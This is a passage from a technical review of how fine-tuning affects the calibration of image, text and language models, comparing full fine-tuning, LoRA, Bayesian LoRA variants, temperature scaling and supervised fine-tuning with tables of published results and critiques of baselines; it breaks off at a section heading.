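Shifts can harm calibration even when training does not distort the pre-trained features. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines 16 encoders pre-trained for images of the Earth's surface. It keeps the encoders frozen, trains only the components on top of them, and still finds calibration failures under shifts such as added cloud.

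They leave open whether full fine-tuning would help. They cite another study in which accuracy on unfamiliar satellite data barely depended on the fine-tuning method, and infer that the failures would probably remain. This inference is weak, as they acknowledge, because accuracy and calibration often respond differently to the same change.

### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

The most direct way to test whether fine-tuning harms calibration is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. CLIP allows this comparison because it can classify images without a new head. The user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a fox" for each class, and CLIP turns the similarity between the image and each phrase into a logit. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

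Zero-shot CLIP is often reasonably well calibrated, but not on every task. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.43 and an accuracy of 74.3% across ten datasets of specialised images. The ECE on individual datasets ranges from 1.60 to 9.12. Naganuma and colleagues tested three CLIP models without fine-tuning them and found that the ECE rose with the size of the image encoder. However, the two smaller encoders were ResNets and the largest was a transformer, so they differed in architecture as well as size.

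*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often made CLIP miscalibrated in earlier work. Its own experiments use federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Prompt tuning keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a few vectors that replace words like "a photo of a". It left CLIP more miscalibrated in federated learning than in ordinary training. Fine-tuning CLIP's own weights gave a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

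In other results, ordinary prompt tuning improved calibration on shifted images. *M-PFT* (2026), which proposes a new form of prompt tuning, reports results on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. For the classes in the fine-tuning data, average ECE was 3.92 for zero-shot CLIP, 3.00 with ordinary prompt tuning and 2.03 with the new method.

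A difference of 0.9 points, averaged over only four datasets, is small, but it is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning always damages a well-calibrated model. Labelled examples can correct errors in the zero-shot probabilities, for instance where a written phrase describes a class badly.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) offers an explanation for both outcomes. It tests five fine-tuning methods on 11 datasets and traces changes in calibration to a mismatch between the change in the logits and the change in accuracy. The model stays calibrated if both rise together, becomes overconfident if the logits grow faster than accuracy justifies, and becomes underconfident if they grow more slowly.

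The same fine-tuned model can be underconfident on the classes it was fine-tuned on and overconfident on others. Suppose zero-shot CLIP has 65% accuracy and 65% mean confidence on both groups, and fine-tuning raises mean confidence to 72% on both. If accuracy rises to 80% on the fine-tuned classes but stays at 65% on the others, the model is underconfident by 8 points on the fine-tuned classes and overconfident by 7 on the others. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* describes this pattern in prompt-tuned CLIP.

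A single temperature cannot correct both errors, because the trained classes need larger logits and the new classes need smaller ones. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* therefore keeps the original CLIP as a reference. For each image, it compares the logits of the original and fine-tuned models and uses the difference to choose a separate scaling factor. This leaves the fine-tuned model's accuracy unchanged, and the paper reports better calibration with all five fine-tuning methods. Running both models adds computation to each prediction.

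Vision-language models that write out their answers have no fixed list of class phrases, so researchers sometimes ask them to state their confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of these models overstated their confidence, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was well calibrated across the tasks. Models trained to reason about images were generally better calibrated than models trained only to follow instructions. This ranking is weak evidence about ERM itself, because stated confidence is not a softmax probability and the models differ in much more than their fine-tuning.

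## Experiments that change one part of the recipe

The models in these comparisons differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what makes a fine-tuned network overconfident. Researchers can learn more by keeping the pre-trained network and the labelled data fixed, changing one part of the fine-tuning procedure, and comparing the result with ordinary ERM.

Each change tests a different explanation of overconfidence. If a network becomes overconfident because it loses what it learned in pre-training, keeping its weights close to their pre-trained values should help. If the only problem is that its logits are too large, dividing them by a constant should be enough. If the cause is keeping only one of many equally good sets of weights, averaging over several sets should help, mostly on unfamiliar inputs. If the loss lacks a term for inputs outside the training data, adding one should lower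 confidence on those inputs.

### Staying close to the pre-trained network

He and colleagues tested the first explanation on RoBERTa-base, using the same three pairs of familiar and shifted datasets as *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. Some of their methods freeze the pre-trained weights and train a small addition. These include LoRA, adapters (small extra modules inside each layer) and prefix tuning (which gives the attention layers extra trainable vectors).

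Other methods train all the weights but keep them near their starting values $w_0$. Pre-trained weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$ to the loss. Mixout replaces randomly chosen weights with their pre-trained values at every training step. Joint training trains the network on the labelled examples and the word-filling task from pre-training at the same time.

The table gives the ECE on the shifted datasets and the accuracy on the familiar ones, averaged over five runs of three epochs each.

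| Method | ECE, MNLI | ECE, Twitter | ECE, HellaSWAG | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, Quora | Accuracy, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.06 | 10.09 | 8.80 | 91.89 | 91.26 | 83.98 |
| Adapters | 1.98 | 9.84 | 11.13 | 91.30 | 90.18 | 82.37 |
| LoRA | 1.70 | 8.55 | 4.38 | 89.86 | 88.54 | 80.01 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.53 | 8.02 | 5.76 | 89.08 | 87.67 | 80.66 |
| Pre-trained weight decay | 0.87 | 8.01 | 8.21 | 91.09 | 89.95 | 84.15 |
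| Mixout | 1.14 | 5.75 | 7.52 | 90.70 | 89.77 | 83.17 |
| Joint training, task text | 1.26 | 6.49 | 7.64 | 91.95 | 90.42 | 84.49 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia text | 1.20 | 1.27 | 5.23 | 91.74 | 90.50 | 83.51 |

The alternatives had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons, which supports the idea that forgetting harms calibration. The exception was adapters on HellaSWAG.

But if overwritten weights were the main cause, freezing them should have helped more than it did. On the Twitter pairs, adapters removed only 0.25 points of a 10-point error, and LoRA removed about 1.5. However, freezing the weights does not guarantee unchanged features, because the trained additions alter the inputs to later layers.

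LoRA also lost 2.0 points of accuracy on SNLI, 2.7 on Quora and 4.0 on SWAG. A network that fits its labels less closely tends to be less confident, so part of LoRA's advantage may come from weaker training rather than better-preserved features. On the commonsense task, LoRA's ECE halved on HellaSWAG but rose from 1.38 to 5.12 on the familiar SWAG data, as one would expect if LoRA had lowered confidence on both. Mixout's gain on the Twitter pairs also came with a drop in accuracy, from 86.15% to 83.69%.

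Joint training on Wikipedia text reduced the ECE on the Twitter pairs to 1.27 and cost only 0.8 points of accuracy on Quora. This version changes several things at once, though. The network fills in masked words in Wikipedia passages, and its targets are the original network's probabilities $p_0$ instead of the actual missing words. The full objective is

$$\text{cross-entropy on the labels} \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) \;+\; \beta\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$$

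where $p$ is the network's current prediction for a masked word and $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of a labelled example. With the task's own text and the actual missing words as targets, the ECE was 6.49. Continuing the word-filling task in this simpler form therefore gave 3.6 points of the improvement, and the other 5.2 came with the change of text and targets. The last term in the objective is a further complication. Shorter feature vectors produce smaller logits unless the head's weights grow to compensate, so this term could reduce overconfidence even if the network forgot just as much.

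He and colleagues also found that joint training on Wikipedia text lowered the network's confidence on unrelated Wikipedia passages, which was close to 100% after full fine-tuning. The passages came from WikiText-103, as did the extra training text, so this is a weak test of how the network would treat other unrelated text. A more informative result came from the version trained on task text, whose features clearly separated the Wikipedia passages from question pairs but whose confidence on the passages stayed too high. Features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs therefore don't guarantee low confidence, because the head can still turn them into large logits.

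The size of the logits matters even when a method does not try to preserve features. Mixup trains on blends of two examples and blends their labels to match, so the network rarely has to give one class a probability of one. In results that He and colleagues copied from an earlier paper, mixup had an ECE of 3.96 on the Twitter pairs and 1.86 on HellaSWAG. Only joint training on Wikipedia text did better on the Twitter pairs, and no other method in the table did better on HellaSWAG. Label smoothing also softens the targets. Adding it to joint training on Wikipedia text reduced the ECE on HellaSWAG from 5.23 to 1.62, but raised it slightly on the other two shifted datasets.

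Work on vision-language models also suggests that a fine-tuned model can keep its abilities without being well calibrated. Several "robust fine-tuning" methods aim to keep these models accurate on shifted images. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that existing methods worsen ECE, and argues that their designers overlooked calibration. Kumar and colleagues' recipe of probing first also improved accuracy under shift but not calibration.

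### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Temperature scaling tests whether the logits are merely too large. After training, it divides every logit by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the wildlife classifier's logits of 2, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers its confidence in "deer" from 0.67 to 0.51. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest.

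The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled examples. Setting the derivative of the NLL to zero gives the condition that this temperature has to meet:

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik}$$

The left side is the sum of the correct labels' logits. The right side is the expected value of that sum if the scaled probabilities were correct. In an overconfident network the right side is larger, and raising $T$ reduces it until the two sides match. They match only over the held-out set as a whole, so the same temperature can be too low for some kinds of input and too high for others.

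The temperature is fitted on held-out examples that all come from the familiar source, so it is often too low for shifted data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) demonstrated this by comparing methods on increasingly distorted data. Temperature scaling did well on familiar data and under small shifts, but deep ensembles did better as the shift grew.

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) compare temperature scaling with the other methods in the table, which average over several sets of weights. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested it on the two parts of ARC, also science questions, and on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table's ARC figures are averages over the two parts,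 and its MMLU figures are averages over the four subjects.

| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, ARC (small shift) | ECE, MMLU (large shift) | NLL, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA (MAP) | 9.8 | 19.0 | 35.5 | 2.08 |
| LoRA with temperature scaling | 7.2 | 7.9 | 18.2 | 1.41 |
| Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | 4.7 | 14.9 | 30.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 5.4 | 18.1 | 34.3 | 1.34 |
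| Laplace, all LoRA weights | 3.5 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 1.39 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 7.5 | 19.2 | 1.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 1.28 |

With ordinary LoRA, confidence fell much less than accuracy when the questions became harder. Accuracy fell from 77.7% on OpenBookQA to an average of 42.2% on the MMLU subjects. Mean confidence fell only from 87.5% to 77.7%, assuming all the calibration error was overconfidence.

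Temperature scaling, which fits a single number to familiar questions, removed about half the calibration error under the large shift, so oversized logits explain a good part of the problem. The remaining 18 points are still a serious error. A model that gave each of the four options a probability of one quarter would have an NLL of 1.39. Ordinary LoRA's NLL was much worse than this on the MMLU subjects, and temperature scaling only brought it to about the same level.

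The same comparison is noisy, as its accuracy figures show. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer a network picks, yet the reported accuracy on engineering is 41.2% for ordinary LoRA and 44.4% with temperature scaling. The two rows must come from different networks or different test procedures. Gaps of two or three points are therefore too small to rank the methods reliably.

### Averaging over several sets of LoRA weights

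In theory, averaging predictions over plausible sets of weights lowers confidence wherever those predictions disagree. The methods in the table differ in where they get the sets of weights. The ensemble of checkpoints uses weights that the developer saved during one run, which takes less compute than training a deep ensemble. *Bayesian low-rank adaptation for large language models* (2023) introduces Laplace-LoRA, which applies a Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights after ordinary training. The paper argues that Bayesian methods are more useful in fine-tuning than in pre-training, because pre-training datasets are so large that the resulting models already seem reasonably well calibrated.

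BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA learn a distribution during training instead. BLoB gives the entries of the LoRA matrix $A$ a normal distribution. Bayesian-LoRA makes both $A$ and $B$ random, but controls each through a much smaller random matrix, which keeps the number of extra weights low. Both methods minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[n\hat R(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big)$$

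where $q$ is the learned distribution over weights and $p$ is the prior. The first term is the usual training loss, averaged over random draws of the weights. It favours a narrow distribution around weights that fit the data. The second term penalises a distribution that is far from the prior, so $q$ stays wide in directions where the data give little reason to narrow it. ERM has no counterpart to this width, since it evaluates the loss at a single point.

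In Lin and colleagues' comparison, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest average ECE under the large shift, at 15.2 points, only 3 points below temperature scaling. Laplace over all the LoRA weights did best under the small shift. On six familiar benchmarks, ordinary LoRA had an average ECE of 18.0. Temperature scaling reduced it to 6.4 and the three main Bayesian methods reduced it to about 5, so most of the improvement over ERM did not require averaging.

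The last-layer version of Laplace barely reduced ECE under either shift. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a distribution over the last layer is enough to limit confidence infinitely far from the data, but questions about law are not far away in that sense. The last-layer version had a slightly better NLL than the full one, however, which complicates this reading. On engineering, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 38.9% and an ECE of 39.7, which implies a mean confidence of nearly 80% if it was overconfident. Such a model would normally have an NLL of about 1.7, but the reported figure is 1.27, so one of these values may be wrong.

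Lin and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to changing only one thing. They trained Bayesian-LoRA on OpenBookQA with almost no randomness in its weights, and its accuracy of 77.8% and ECE of 9.8 were nearly identical to those of ordinary LoRA. When they restored the randomness and kept the same simple form of distribution, accuracy was 79.0% and ECE fell to 5.8. This is good evidence that random weights improve calibration on familiar data. It does not show whether the benefit comes from averaging the predictions or from training under noise, which makes it harder for the network to fit each label exactly.

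Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, offer some evidence on that question. A LoRA correction of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ simpler corrections, each the product of one column $b_j$ of $B$ and one row $a_j$ of $A$. Their method, DALorRA, puts a random switch on each:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

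DALorRA trains how often each switch is on, along with $A$ and $B$. To predict, it draws ten random settings of the switches and averages the resulting probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, it adds only 520 trainable parameters to LoRA's 4.5 million.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the random switches with their average values at prediction time, so that each answer needed only one pass. They report that calibration remained competitive, which suggests that part of the gain comes from training with random switches and not from averaging predictions over several passes.

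Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on ARC and on college-level chemistry and physics questions from MMLU. The last two columns are again averages.

| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, ARC (small shift) | ECE, chemistry and physics (large shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA without weight decay | 9.8 | 12.6 | 35.4 |
| LoRA with weight decay (MAP) | 12.2 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.2 | 9.3 | 22.9 |
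| Laplace-LoRA | 8.9 | 7.8 | 13.8 |
| BLoB | 3.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| DALorRA | 3.1 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| C-LoRA | 6.5 | 6.3 | 28.4 |
| SoRA | 8.7 | 7.9 | 15.0 |

Weight decay did not improve calibration here, perhaps because the penalty was too weak to limit the logits much. The deep ensemble reduced the error under the large shift by about a third. Its members all start from the same pre-trained network, so they probably share many mistakes.

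SoRA's result is the hardest to reconcile with the Bayesian explanation. Like ordinary LoRA, it ends with a single set of weights, but it learns to switch off unneeded rank components. Under the large shift, it matched DALorRA's average ECE of 15.0, while C-LoRA, a Bayesian method whose uncertainty depends on the input, had nearly twice that error. Limiting how much the correction can fit may therefore matter as much as averaging. However, SoRA lost accuracy under the small shift, scoring 69.8% on the harder part of ARC compared with 81.5% for LoRA without weight decay.

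The chemistry and physics sets are small, so it is hard to say how much calibration error remains. Most of the published accuracies on them are multiples of 1/288, which suggests three runs of 96 questions each. If the answers to 96 such questions fell evenly into five to ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 9 to 11 points. A measured ECE of 15 may therefore include much chance error, but ordinary LoRA's 35 is far too large to be noise. MMLU has many more questions on law than on chemistry or physics, so Bayesian-LoRA's ECE of 16.5 on law is harder to explain by chance.

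The extra computing time for averaging varied by method. Lin and colleagues found that Bayesian-LoRA took 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA to train and 2.8 times as long to predict with four samples. Laplace over all the LoRA weights added only 12% to training time, but predictions took 4.4 times as long. Zhang and colleagues found that DALorRA with ten samples took six to eight times as long as LoRA to evaluate the test sets, and BLoB took about ten times as long. Temperature scaling avoids almost all of this extra time, and its ECE is only a few points higher than that of the best of these methods.

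### Lowering confidence on chosen inputs

Neither temperature scaling nor averaging lets the developer specify where confidence should be low. Rudner and colleagues do this through the prior. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, apply the same kind of prior to hospital records and derive it in steps:

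1. Choose context points, where the network ought to be uncertain, and define a cost $c(w)$ that rises as its logits there move away from zero, as in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*.
2. Imagine a yes-or-no observation in which "yes" means that the network is suitably uncertain on the context points. Make the probability of "yes" proportional to $e^{-c(w)}$.
3. Take an ordinary prior $p(w)$ and condition it on "yes". Bayes' rule gives a new prior proportional to $p(w)\,e^{-c(w)}$, which favours weights that leave the network uncertain on the context points.
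4. Train on the labelled examples with the new prior.

The loss for the last step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[n\hat R(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big) + \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[c(w)\big]$$

The first two terms are the same as in BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA, and the third is the penalty at the context points. One could also keep a single set of weights and add $c(w)$ to the ERM loss with weight decay. The prior therefore combines two changes, a distribution over weights and a penalty on confidence at chosen inputs, and a good experiment has to separate their effects.

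Rudner and colleagues report that their prior significantly improved calibration, selective prediction and the detection of semantic shift in image and text classification. Lechuga López and colleagues give more detailed results for a network that predicts whether patients in intensive care will die in hospital. The network's inputs are the first 48 hours of a patient's records and a chest X-ray. They trained it on 4,485 patients and tested it on 1,242.

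The context points were built without labels. Most are corrupted copies of the training examples, with noise added to the records, the order of events reversed, or the X-ray blurred, flipped or inverted. Another 862 are real examples whose X-ray features and record features do not match well. The assumption is that such a mismatch marks a patient whose outcome is hard to predict.

The AUROC in the next table is the probability that the network predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived. For the selective AUROC, the researchers discarded the most uncertain predictions, from 0% to 99% of the total, and averaged the AUROC of the rest across these levels.

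| Method | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.819 | 0.659 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.820 | 0.657 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 |
| Bayesian network, ordinary prior | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Bayesian network, mismatched pairs as context | 0.821 | 0.749 |
| Bayesian network, corrupted copies as context | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Bayesian network, both kinds of context | 0.835 | 0.857 |

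Temperature scaling could not have helped here, because it does not reorder predictions in a two-class task. The small differences from the single network are noise.

Changing only the prior of the Bayesian network raised the selective AUROC from 0.711 to 0.857, whereas moving from a single network to a distribution over weights with an ordinary prior had added just 0.05. Corrupted copies alone produced almost 90% of the improvement from the new prior. A penalty at suitable inputs seems to matter more than Bayesian averaging, but testing this directly would require a single network with the same penalty.

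The size of a selective AUROC needs careful interpretation because the score depends heavily on which patients remain after uncertain predictions are discarded. For the single network, discarding these predictions lowered the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.66. Most patients survive, so most confident predictions are of survival, and the few deaths among them are cases the network had ranked badly. A gain of 0.2 in selective AUROC therefore does not correspond to a particular reduction in errors.

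The benefit also depended on the kind of data. With records alone, the selective AUROC rose from 0.670 for the single network to 0.807 with the prior. With X-rays alone, the selective AUROC stayed at 0.57. The test patients came from the same source as the training patients, so the experiment does not show whether the uncertainty results on blurred X-rays would hold for images from another hospital's scanner. The network is much smaller than a typical language model, with a 34-layer image encoder and a two-layer recurrent network for the records.

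### How strong the ERM baselines are

Nearly all the researchers who ran these ERM baselines were proposing an alternative to ERM, so they had much more reason to tune their own method than to find the best learning rate or number of epochs for the baseline. Confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off, so a baseline trained for too long can look far worse calibrated while losing hardly any accuracy.

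He and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of the other methods but ran full fine-tuning with a software library's default settings. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* provides a partial check, since it reports earlier results for the same model and datasets. For inference and paraphrase under shift, its ECEs are within about half a point of He and colleagues' results. For commonsense, it reports 11.93, while they found 8.80. The adapters' 11.13 falls between these two values, so it is unclear whether adapters are worse than full fine-tuning on HellaSWAG. The improvement from 10.09 to 1.27 on the Twitter pairs is much too large to come from this kind of variation, although a tuned baseline might have narrowed it.

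The ordinary LoRA baseline in Lin and colleagues' study looks weaker. On the smallest version of WinoGrande, a two-option task, it had an NLL of 2.75, while guessing gives 0.69. The researchers say they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL for every method. A checkpoint chosen this way should not do so much worse than guessing on test data from the same source, so either the stopping rule did not work as described for this baseline or the validation set was a poor guide to test performance.

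The paper's largest claim is an 84% reduction in ECE relative to this baseline, from 30.8 to 4.9. Temperature scaling alone reached an ECE of 12.8, but its NLL was lower than Bayesian-LoRA's, at 0.68 compared with 0.79. A model with Bayesian-LoRA's accuracy of 70.9% that always gave a confidence of 0.709 would have an NLL of 0.60. Bayesian-LoRA may therefore make some very confident errors despite its low ECE.

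Zhang and colleagues leave temperature scaling out of their main comparison, so we cannot tell how much of DALorRA's advantage it would have matched by fitting a single number. Their timing experiments used 2,000 training steps with four examples each, which is more than twelve passes through WinoGrande's small training set of 640 examples. If the main results used the same schedule, ordinary LoRA had plenty of time to memorise the labels.

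Both LoRA studies find that ERM is poorly calibrated under a large shift, with an average ECE of about 35 points on two different language models. These results are not fully independent, because both studies follow the experimental settings of the Laplace-LoRA paper. A training schedule that suits Laplace-LoRA, which corrects overconfidence after training, may not suit ERM on its own.

Lechuga López and colleagues tuned the baseline most thoroughly. They tried 50 settings for the single network, including different learning rates and between 5 and 30 epochs, and ran each setting five times. But they chose among the settings by AUROC on the validation set, which depends only on how the network ranks patients by risk. A developer who needed good probabilities would choose the learning rate and stopping point by validation NLL, and then fit a temperature. None of these studies clearly reports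 a baseline tuned this way and tested on shifted data, so the gap between ERM and its alternatives could be considerably smaller than the published figures.

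## Evidence from language models that generate text

Most of the networks discussed so far choose from a short list of answers. A model that generates text chooses one token at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Developers also tend to train such models in several stages, and only the first is ERM in the sense used so far. This makes it harder to tell how much of a chat model's overconfidence comes from ERM.

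### Supervised fine-tuning and the stages after it

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the open OLMo language models, describes the three stages of a common recipe. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on prompts paired with written answers. If $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the answer to prompt $x_i$, and the answers contain $N$ tokens in total, the loss is

$$\hat R(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p_w\big(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\big)$$

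This is ERM with the cross-entropy loss applied to each token. Multiple-choice tasks like those in the LoRA experiments are a special case in which the answer is a single letter.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss makes the model give each token the probability that the people who wrote the answers would use it. This can differ from the probability that the answer is true. If 30% of the writers repeat a common misconception, the model with the lowest loss gives that misconception a probability of 0.30, even though it is false.

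SFT also creates a distribution shift between training and use. During training, the model predicts each token from preceding text written by a human or another model, but in use it continues its own output. After an unusual mistake, the rest of its answer depends on text unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, where the loss does little to constrain its probabilities.

The second stage is often direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO also minimises an average loss over a fixed dataset, but that loss depends on how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss can fall even if both answers become less probable, so it does not reward correct probabilities for the answers.

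The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. In the OLMo recipe, a fixed rule checks whether an answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the available evidence gives A a 60% chance of being right and B 40%. Under cross-entropy, the best probability for A is 0.60. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers A with probability $p$ earns on average

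$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

The expected reward is highest at $p = 1$, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which reduces this effect. If the starting model gave A a probability of 0.60 and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a weight of 0.1, the expected reward minus the penalty is highest when A has a probability of 0.92.

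A chat model that has been through all three stages may be overconfident even if SFT did not worsen its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states the common view that base models (models after pre-training only) are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that later training worsens their calibration. Attributing the overconfidence to ERM would require comparing the base model with the same model straight after SFT.

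### Measuring confidence in a written answer

Researchers use three main kinds of confidence score for written answers. The first uses token probabilities. Suppose a model writes "The capital is Canberra" as four tokens, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40. Their average is 0.83, even though "Canberra", the only word that matters, has a probability of 0.40. Their product, 0.37, is the probability of this exact wording. It understates the probability of the answer, because the model could also have written "It's Canberra".

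The second kind measures agreement between samples. The model answers the same question several times, and its confidence is the share of answers that mean the same thing. Seven matching answers out of ten would give 0.70. Grouping answers by meaning solves the wording problem, but sampling several answers takes more computation. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every sample, which gives a wrong answer high confidence.

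The third kind is stated confidence, where the model writes a number such as "80%" or a phrase such as "fairly high". In a related method called P(True), the researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is right, and reads the probability of the token "true". Stated confidence can be used with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. But a written "80%" is generated text, and SFT trains the model to produce good confidence statements only if the training answers contain them.

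### A comparison of 216 combinations before and after SFT

*Confident in a Confidence Score* isolates the supervised stage by fine-tuning existing models and comparing their confidence before and after. The researchers tested all 216 combinations of three tasks, six models and twelve confidence scores. The tasks were translation from English to Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The models ranged from BART-base, with well under a billion weights, to Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. The scores used token probabilities, agreement between outputs, or both. The researchers mostly got different outputs by running the model three times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units.

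Translations are rarely simply right or wrong, so the researchers replaced ECE with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one rejects answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and records the average quality of those that remain. A useful confidence score makes this average rise quickly. The PRR compares the area under the resulting curve with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first:

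$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, if a model gives four answers and three are right, the PRR depends on where the wrong answer ranks by confidence.

| Confidence of the wrong answer | Average quality after rejecting 0, 1, 2 and 3 answers | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Second lowest | 0.75, 0.67, 1, 1 | 0.56 |
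| Second highest | 0.75, 0.67, 0.50, 1 | −0.11 |
| Highest | 0.75, 0.67, 0.50, 0 | −1.44 |

The PRR depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so it measures ranking, as AUROC does, although the study uses the word "calibration" for it. It cannot detect a general rise in confidence, such as logit growth would cause.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) fell in 112 of the 216 combinations, 43 of them with statistical significance, and rose in 104, 47 of them with statistical significance. The researchers conclude that SFT changes calibration substantially, but that the direction of the change cannot be predicted from the original model.

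The near-even split is less informative than it looks, because some of the twelve scores, such as token probability, rise with the model's confidence, while others, such as entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), fall. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR of the average token probability rose by 0.626 and the PRR of the average token entropy fell by 0.638. Both changes mean that confidence became more useful, but the tally seems to count the first as an improvement and the second as a deterioration. Such pairs would produce a near-even split whatever the effect of SFT.

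Average token probability avoids the problem, since a higher value always means more confidence. Its PRR rose after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five falls were in mathematics and ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, but the same paper's separate list of scores before and after SFT shows no fall larger than 0.23 for this measure in mathematics. Because the mathematics figures conflict, the results for translation and question answering deserve more trust. In those tasks, SFT usually improved the ranking.

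The result also depends on which earlier version of the model the final one is compared with. The researchers point out that an untuned model may continue the text instead of doing the task, in which case its confidence is a poor indicator of the quality of an answer. They therefore also compared the model after one epoch with the final model. The PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of those falls were significant. Most of the large changes evidently happened while the model was learning what the task was.

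In ten-epoch runs, the PRR of some scores dropped by almost 0.29 within a single epoch. Varying the number of training examples between 100 and 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 combinations, but in only 13 when the number of training steps was fixed at 2,500. Part of the apparent effect of more data therefore came from longer training.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence after SFT

The same researchers tracked how the confidence and quality of individual answers changed between the first epoch and the end of training. They called a change relatively overconfident if confidence rose while quality fell, and relatively underconfident if the reverse happened. When they measured confidence with token probabilities, relative overconfidence was more common in five of the six models. On SQuAD, 51% of Llama 3.1's answers became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident.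 Flan-T5 was the exception, with 80% of its translations becoming relatively underconfident.

Confidence tended to rise whether or not the answers improved, which fits the theory of logit growth. BART's confidence on SQuAD and mathematics was also slightly higher for inputs that resembled its training examples. The confidence of such a model partly reflects how familiar a question is, and familiarity does not guarantee a correct answer.

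Scores based on agreement tended towards underconfidence instead. For translation, 54% of BART's answers and 61% of Flan-T5's became relatively underconfident, while about 5% became relatively overconfident. In the larger models, confidence and quality mostly rose or fell together.

This result is doubtful because the agreement score, the variance in BLEU (a measure of overlap between texts), is high when the outputs disagree. The paper's definitions don't make clear whether the score's sign was reversed. If it wasn't, a fall in disagreement would count as a fall in confidence, and the apparent underconfidence would be overconfidence.

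The study also gives little evidence about unfamiliar data. Only the translation models were trained and tested on different corpora, with training pairs from NLLB and 253 test sentences from FLORES, but the language pair and task stayed the same. For SQuAD and GSM8K, the test questions came from the same source as the training questions.

In a final experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and used the models' confidence to pick out right answers. The AUROC fell in 35 of 72 combinations of model and score, though the direction of the scores again complicates this count. More importantly, confidence was nearly useless throughout. The average AUROC for token probability across the six models was 0.53 before full fine-tuning and 0.55 after it, where 0.5 is chance.

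### Base models, instruction tuning and the chat template

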